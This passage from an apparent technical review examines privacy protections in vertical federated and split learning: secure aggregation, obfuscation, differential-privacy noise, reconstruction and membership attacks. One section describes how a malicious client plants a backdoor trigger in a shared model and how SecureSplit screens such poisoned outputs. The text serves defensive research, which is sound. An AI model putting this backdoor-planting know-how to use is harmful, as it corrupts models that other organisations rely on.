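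Tran and colleagues found that their method was much more accurate than local noise, but their comparison exaggerates the advantage. For the local-noise baseline, they added normally distributed noise with a variance of 2M/(bβ²) to each number. By the estimate above, one-eighth of that variance, M/(4bβ²), would give the same privacy when C = 1. With four clients, the baseline's totals had 32 times the variance of the method's totals, when a fair comparison would give four times.

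A client on its own must use local noise. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coin tosses for a user who sends text to a language model. Its privacy formula for one client closely matches the estimate above. A trained encoder first shortens the list of numbers for each token, which reduces both the traffic and the noise needed, because the privacy loss adds up over the numbers sent. The server then expands the lists and places a "soft prompt", a set of trained vectors, in front of them to help the model work despite the noise.

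Compression can help privacy in the same way when secure aggregation is used. If clients projected 64 numbers down to 16 and then limited the range of those 16, the total privacy loss would fall to a quarter with the same noise per number.

### Does PBM-VFL save traffic?

The paper reports that PBM-VFL needed as little as 345 megabytes to reach 80% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 4,300 for training without noise or quantization. This 12-fold reduction is impossible under the paper's own formula for communication volume. The server returns every gradient number at 32 bits in both cases, so each pass of PBM-VFL transfers more than half as much data as an unprotected pass, and PBM-VFL also needed more passes.

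The formula multiplies the number of values by the bits needed to send each one in both directions. Each pass covers 50,000 photographs, with 16 values per photograph for each of four clients, or 3.2 million values in total. Without quantization, each value takes 64 bits, so the 21 training passes come to 4,300 megabits, or 538 megabytes. The published figure for the baseline therefore appears to be in megabits.

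| Method | Passes | Published traffic | Recalculated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or quantization | 21 | 4,300 MB | 538 MB |
| b = 16, β = 0.15 | 30 | 345 MB | 456 MB |
| b = 8, β = 0.15 | 38 | 430 MB | 562 MB |
| b = 16, β = 0.10 | 41 | 470 MB | 623 MB |

The other published figures are about a quarter lower than the formula gives, which suggests they used a different conversion. That conversion would put the baseline at about 430 megabytes. Either way, the best setting reduces traffic by 15% to 20%, and the setting with b = 16 and β = 0.10 uses more traffic than unprotected training.

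The paper's appendix supports this reading. On two smaller datasets, when PBM-VFL needed as many passes as the baseline, it saved about 40% to 45%, as the formula predicts. Larger savings would require compressing the gradient too.

### Adding noise to the trained model

Secret sharing protects the computation but not the resulting model, so the servers in Jin and colleagues' three-server protocol also add noise during training. In the basic version, the clients use fixed pretrained layers, and the servers train only the final part of the model.

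1. Each client runs its layers once on every record and sends secret shares of the partial outputs to the servers. The label holder does the same with the labels.
2. At the start of each pass, the servers shuffle the shared records without learning the new order. This restores the uncertainty about batches that PBM-VFL lacks.
3. They compute a gradient for each record on the shares and scale down any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no record can have too much influence.
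4. They add up the gradients in the batch and add noise that they generated jointly, so no single server knows it.
5. They update the shared model. Only the final model becomes readable.

This needs much less noise than protecting each partial output, because the noise covers a sum over 128 records. A second version skips the shuffle and uses noise that partly cancels from one step to the next. A third version also trains some client layers. The servers send each client a noisy gradient for the whole batch, and the client uses it to estimate the gradients for individual records.

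In a CIFAR-10 test with two clients, client layers pretrained on ImageNet and 100 passes over the data, the basic version reached 63.7% accuracy at ε = 1 and 73.9% at ε = 10. The local-noise baseline reached only 10.3% and 28.2%, where guessing would give 10%, but it was a weak baseline because it added noise to 1,000 numbers per client. In a separate test with 20 passes, FedBCD, an earlier method adapted to use local noise, sent 60 numbers per client. It reached 68.2% at ε = 1, slightly ahead of the basic version's 66.7%, and 71.7% at ε = 8, close to the basic version's 72.4%.

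Much of the accuracy loss probably occurred because only the unprotected version trained the client layers, and noise may not be the main cause. With layers pretrained on CIFAR-100, which resembles the private data more closely, accuracy after 20 passes was 91.4% without protection, 81.2% at ε = 1 and 81.7% at ε = 10. Raising ε from 1 to 10 reduces the noise, so it should have improved accuracy more if noise caused most of the ten-point loss.

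Jin and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack. It had an AUC of 0.68 (0.5 is random guessing) against the unprotected model and at most 0.52 against the protected models at ε = 8. Secret sharing alone would not have changed the 0.68, because the attack only queries the finished model.

On a simulated local network, the basic version took 14.9 seconds per batch, or about 1.6 hours per pass over CIFAR-10, and used 474 megabytes of traffic per batch. Training the client layers as well took 133 seconds per batch, or over 14 hours per pass, and used 6.2 gigabytes per batch. These times come from a single processor thread and leave out work that the servers can do in advance.

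Collusion also affects the two designs differently. If two of the three servers pool their shares, they can read every partial output without noise. In PBM-VFL, each client adds its noise before sending anything, so colluders who subtract everyone else's contributions still get only a noisy version of the last client's. With four clients, however, that client's privacy loss is four times as high as when the others keep their values secret.

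## Does obfuscation still help once partial outputs are securely aggregated?

Obfuscation can still help after secure aggregation, mainly when few clients take part, their data are closely related, or some collude with the server. It adds little when there are many honest clients with unrelated data. No published experiment appears to have tested the two protections separately and together under the same attack.

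### An example with two clients

Suppose a bank and a hospital each hold two measurements of the same person, 4 and 1 at the bank and 2 and 1 at the hospital. Each client has one linear layer, as in the system by Qiu and colleagues. Here the layer outputs the sum and difference of the client's two measurements, so the bank's partial output is (5, 3) and the hospital's is (3, 1). The server adds them to get (8, 4) and multiplies the first number by 0.1 to predict 0.8. The server also knows both clients' weights.

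The prediction does not depend on the second number, so the clients can obfuscate their outputs by leaving it out. The bank then sends 5 and the hospital sends 3.

| Protection | What the server sees | What it learns alone | What it learns about the hospital if the bank colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (5, 3) and (3, 1) | All four measurements | Both measurements, 2 and 1 |
| Obfuscation only | 5 and 3 | Each client's total | The total, 3 |
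| Secure aggregation only | (8, 4) | The first measurements add up to 6 and the second to 2 | Both measurements, 2 and 1 |
| Both | 8 | All four measurements add up to 8 | The total, 3 |

If the server acts alone, secure aggregation or obfuscation by itself leaves it with two equations for four unknowns, and using both leaves it with one. If the bank colludes with the server, secure aggregation no longer helps, because they can subtract the bank's (5, 3) from the total (8, 4) to get the hospital's exact partial output. Only obfuscation then stops them from working out each of the hospital's two measurements.

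That protection is weak. If the measurements were yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, a total of 2 would reveal both. Repeated passes reveal more because, as in the toy network, the colluders can work out the sum of the squared measurements, here 5, from how much the hospital's number for the same record changes after a weight update. Two numbers that add up to 3 and whose squares add up to 5 must be 1 and 2, although the colluders still can't tell which measurement is which.

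A leakage penalty in the hospital's training could make this calculation harder, because the weight update would then include a term that the colluders could only estimate.

### The case for using both

Secure aggregation can fail suddenly, and obfuscation would then limit the damage by reducing what each exposed message reveals. Shabbir and colleagues warn that colluding adversaries may get around secure aggregation. Qiu and colleagues point out that secret keys may leak in practice, and recommend replacing them regularly so that a leak exposes fewer messages.

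In a two-party system where the label holder can subtract its own term from the sum, secure aggregation provides no protection, so only obfuscation protects the other party's partial output.

Obfuscation can also protect labels, which secure aggregation does not protect. *FedPass* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) inserts secret "passports" into the model, which are random numbers that determine how a layer scales and shifts its output. The clients use passports to protect their features. The label holder protects its labels by applying its own passport to the sum of the clients' outputs before running its remaining layers.

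Gu and colleagues tested this against a client that attaches a prediction network to its own trained layers and trains the combination on 40 labelled records. On CIFAR-10, the client mislabelled 36.8% of images when the label holder's passports had no random variation, and 54.3% at the recommended setting. The main model's accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 87.0%. Random guessing would mislabel 90%, so the client still learned a lot about the labels.

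### The case against

Some obfuscation methods reduce accuracy considerably. In the test by Li and colleagues, the distance-correlation penalty lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points at its weakest setting. Other methods reduce accuracy much less. In *FedPass*, widening the range of the clients' passports from 1 to 200 lowered accuracy from 87.98% to 87.39%, and training took about as long as without a defence.

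A more general objection to obfuscation is that the sum may already hide enough. With ten unrelated clients, the server's error in guessing one client's number is still 95% of what it was before seeing the total, so obfuscation could restore only the remaining 5%. With two closely related clients, the total may leave only 50% of the original error, so obfuscation could restore much more.

Correlation between clients' data also limits what a client can protect by obfuscating its own output. Even if a hospital removes every trace of smoking from its partial output, an insurer's output may still reveal that the person smokes.

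One client's obfuscation can expose the others, because each client's variation helps hide everyone else's. Suppose three clients have unrelated numbers that vary equally. Seeing the total reduces the server's error in estimating each client's number to 82% of what it would be without the total. If one client halves the spread of its numbers, this figure rises to 94% for that client but falls to 75% for the other two. If all three halve their spread, it stays at 82%. A penalty that only makes the outputs smaller therefore doesn't help once they are summed.

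Pasquini and colleagues write that only cryptographic techniques can make shared learning secure. A client willing to lose some accuracy could also add noise with a formal privacy guarantee. But at the settings Tran and colleagues tested, that guarantee was too weak to mean much, and noise did poorly in Gu and colleagues' measurements. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, noise gave either at least 90% accuracy with a reconstruction error of at most 0.06, or an error of at least 0.11 with at most 70% accuracy. FedPass combined at least 91% accuracy with an error of at least 0.12. The comparison is somewhat unfair to noise, because the attacks targeted individual outputs, and each client needs less noise under secure aggregation.

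For a few organisations with related data, obfuscation seems worth adding if it lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. The case for it is much weaker in a large group whose members are unlikely to collude.

### Which methods work with masks

An obfuscation method works with secure aggregation if each client can apply it before masking and the server needs only the total afterwards.

Local training penalties meet this condition. A client needs only its own inputs and outputs to penalise distance correlation or train against a simulated attacker. It adds the penalty's gradient to the one the server returns, and the messages and masks stay the same. Penalties that use labels are harder to apply because clients in a vertical split usually do not know the classes. The optional penalty in *LightSplit*, for example, pulls together the partial outputs of records in the same class. The server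 could compute such a penalty on the totals instead.

Secret transformations work only if the network can learn to use the transformed outputs. Suppose the hospital in the example swaps its two numbers after training and sends (1, 3) instead of (3, 1). The total becomes (6, 6), and the server predicts 0.6 instead of 0.8. A swap made before training does not harm predictions because the hospital's weights adapt to it, but it then protects the hospital no better than any other weights the server does not know. If the hospital chose at random whether to swap in each batch, the weights would have no fixed order to adapt to.

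Clients in FedPass draw new passports for every batch, but the label holder can still train on the sum of their partial outputs. This probably works because trained layers convert each passport into a scale and a shift, and training can make these less sensitive to which passport was drawn. That reduced sensitivity could also weaken the protection.

*EASTER* (Wang, Gai and colleagues, 2023) lets each client choose its own network architecture and mask its partial output before the label holder combines the outputs. However, every client then receives the combined output so that it can make its own predictions. If there is only one client besides the label holder, that client could subtract its own term and get the label holder's partial output.

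MixGuard, the method that mixes private texts with decoys, is hard to combine with secure aggregation. Each client multiplies its partial outputs by secret numbers and later reverses the mixing. If the bank multiplied its output by 3 and the hospital by 2, no single reversal would recover the sum of their original outputs. If all clients used the same numbers, this would work because the mixing is linear, but any colluding client could then reveal the numbers to the server.

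Model Rake, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, should be easier to combine with masks. Each client privately decides which of its two models handles a record and compares their outputs locally. With four clients, a total could come from any of 16 combinations of models, which should make it harder for the server to fit a copy. This is an untested inference from the design.

The obfuscated outputs must also fit the range the clients agreed on for rounding. If secret shifts make that range ten times as wide, each value needs three or four extra bits to keep the same precision.

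Defences designed for concatenated outputs may lose a little accuracy when the server sums the outputs instead. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (Mao, Xin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on recommendation tasks, measuring how often the right item appeared among the top ten. Summing scored 56.35% on film ratings, against 56.62% for concatenation, and 60.21% on book ratings, against 61.70%. These are averages over 30 runs in which the clients padded their features with zeros to the same length.

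### Screening for poisoned outputs

Masks prevent the server from checking individual clients' outputs. This matters if a malicious client plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. One common countermeasure is the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values at each position before averaging. It cannot work on masked values, because masking hides which of the original values were extreme.

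Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, take a different approach, which is partly compatible with masks. The server first merges the clients' partial outputs for each record and then screens the merged outputs:

1. It compresses each merged output to two numbers in a way that keeps similar records close together.
2. It expands the result with a nonlinear function, which makes poisoned records stand out more.
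3. It finds the median of all the records and draws the smallest sphere around it that contains at least half of them.
4. It enlarges the sphere, by more if the records vary little, and discards every record outside it.

By default, SecureSplit concatenates the clients' outputs, so the server must see each one. But Dou and colleagues also tested averaging, which needs only the sum of the outputs, and secure aggregation could supply that. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for the VILLAIN attack, with one of four clients malicious and 1% of the partial outputs poisoned.

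| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success | Could run on a secure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 57% | No |
| SecureSplit, concatenation | 85% | 6% | No |
| SecureSplit, averaging | 82% | 7% | Yes |

The averaging version blocked the attack almost as well as the default. Dou and colleagues did not add masks, but exact masking would give the server the same averages apart from rounding. The screening would identify suspicious records but not the client that poisoned them.

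Obfuscation could interfere with this kind of screening. Model Rake pushes the outputs of a client's two models apart, so ordinary records may form several groups. A filter built around one median could then discard some of those records.

Screening that needs each client's output would have to run inside a secure computation. The three-server protocol by Jin and colleagues already compares secret-shared numbers, and screening could use these comparisons, but the added checks would further slow a slow system.

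### The missing experiment

Cai and colleagues came closest to testing obfuscation and secure aggregation together when they attacked Fashion-MNIST models trained to 88% accuracy. They tested the attack against weight masks and against unmasked client parts of different depths. Using a deeper client part, which is a simple form of obfuscation, made reconstruction worse. But the attack on the masked version never used a correct total, so the test does not show what a server could recover from one, or whether a deeper client part would reduce what it recovers.

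Their baseline was also too weak. They compared the attack with random guesses between 0 and 1, but always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error about 0.083 lower. The attacker also had the label holder's half of each image and could probably predict much of the other half from it without seeing any partial output. A proper baseline would make that prediction using only the label holder's half.

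FedPass comes close in another way, because it obfuscates the partial outputs and then adds them up. In its CIFAR-10 tests, however, only one client had features, so the sum was just that client's partial output. Another test gave six clients different views of three-dimensional objects, but the attacks still targeted one client's output instead of the sum.

*Defending against Reconstruction Attack in Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) offers a template for a better comparison. It tests a distance-correlation penalty and a second defence separately and together, alongside an undefended model. The same design for obfuscation and secure aggregation would need at least three clients with features, and these conditions:

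- **Four versions of the system.** The researchers would train versions with neither protection, each alone, and both, and report the accuracy of each.
- **The right information for the attacker.** Without aggregation, the attacker gets every partial output. With it, the attacker gets the exact totals. The researchers need not run the cryptography, because its proof says that the masked messages add nothing to the totals.
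- **An attacker that adapts.** It knows the obfuscation method, trains a new attack for each version, and can use totals from repeated passes.
- **Different levels of collusion.** The tests start with the server alone and add clients until only one remains honest.

The benefit of obfuscation would then be the attacker's error with both protections minus its error with secure aggregation alone. Researchers should report this difference for each client, since an average could hide the exposure of the client whose outputs vary most. They should also test related and unrelated features.

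### Why a measured error cannot strengthen the proof

Even a well-designed experiment would not strengthen the formal guarantee for combining obfuscation with secure aggregation. Secure aggregation guarantees that an attacker who sees the masked messages can do practically no better than one who sees only the total. The lowest reconstruction error that any feasible attack could reach from the total is therefore also the limit for attacks on the messages, but the proof does not establish how large that error is.

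An experiment measures the error of one attack. If that error is 0.05, then E, the error of the best possible attack, is at most 0.05. A privacy guarantee needs a lower bound on E, but the experiment gives only an upper bound, and a better attack could have an error close to zero.

The measured error can also change with the attacker's model, even if the defence stays the same. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) reports that leakage fell noticeably when the attacker's stand-in for the client model had different convolutional layers, and dramatically when it had fully connected layers. Leakage fell because the attacker was weaker, and the client's outputs were no safer than before. *PRIVEE* (2025) nevertheless measures privacy by the attacker's mean squared error, counting higher values as better.

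FedPass does have a theorem, but it covers a narrow case. For a client with a linear model that adds a secret passport of m numbers, the probability of recovering the features to within a distance r is at most

πᵐᐟ² × rᵐ / (Γ(1 + m/2) × Nᵐ),

where N is the passport range and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For two numbers, r = 1 and N = 10, the limit is about 3%. The proof treats the attack as a guess at the passport. *FedAdOb* (2024), a later version of the method, repeats the claim that recovery without the passport is exponentially hard.

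An attacker can compare records without guessing the passport, because in the published algorithm a client draws one passport for a whole batch. Suppose the secret shift is 40 and two records have the values 2 and 5. The client sends 42 and 45, which reveals that the values differ by 3. Summing does not prevent this, because the clients' shifts add up to a single shift that cancels when the server subtracts one record's total from another's.

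The measured reconstruction error also depends much less on N than the theorem's limit does. Raising N from 5 to 200 divides the limit by 40ᵐ, but the measured error rose only from 0.1203 to 0.1205.

Differential privacy can be combined with a cryptographic proof because it also covers every attack. Jin and colleagues rely on this when they pair secret sharing with noise, whose limit holds however anyone processes the released results. The combined guarantee is the usual differential-privacy inequality with one extra term. For any set T of conclusions an attacker might draw from the messages,

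P(conclusion in T with the first dataset) ≤ exp(ε) × P(conclusion in T with the second) + δ + a negligible amount.

The negligible amount comes from the cryptography, and ε and δ come from the noise. A measured reconstruction error cannot be used in this inequality because it describes only what one attacker achieved.
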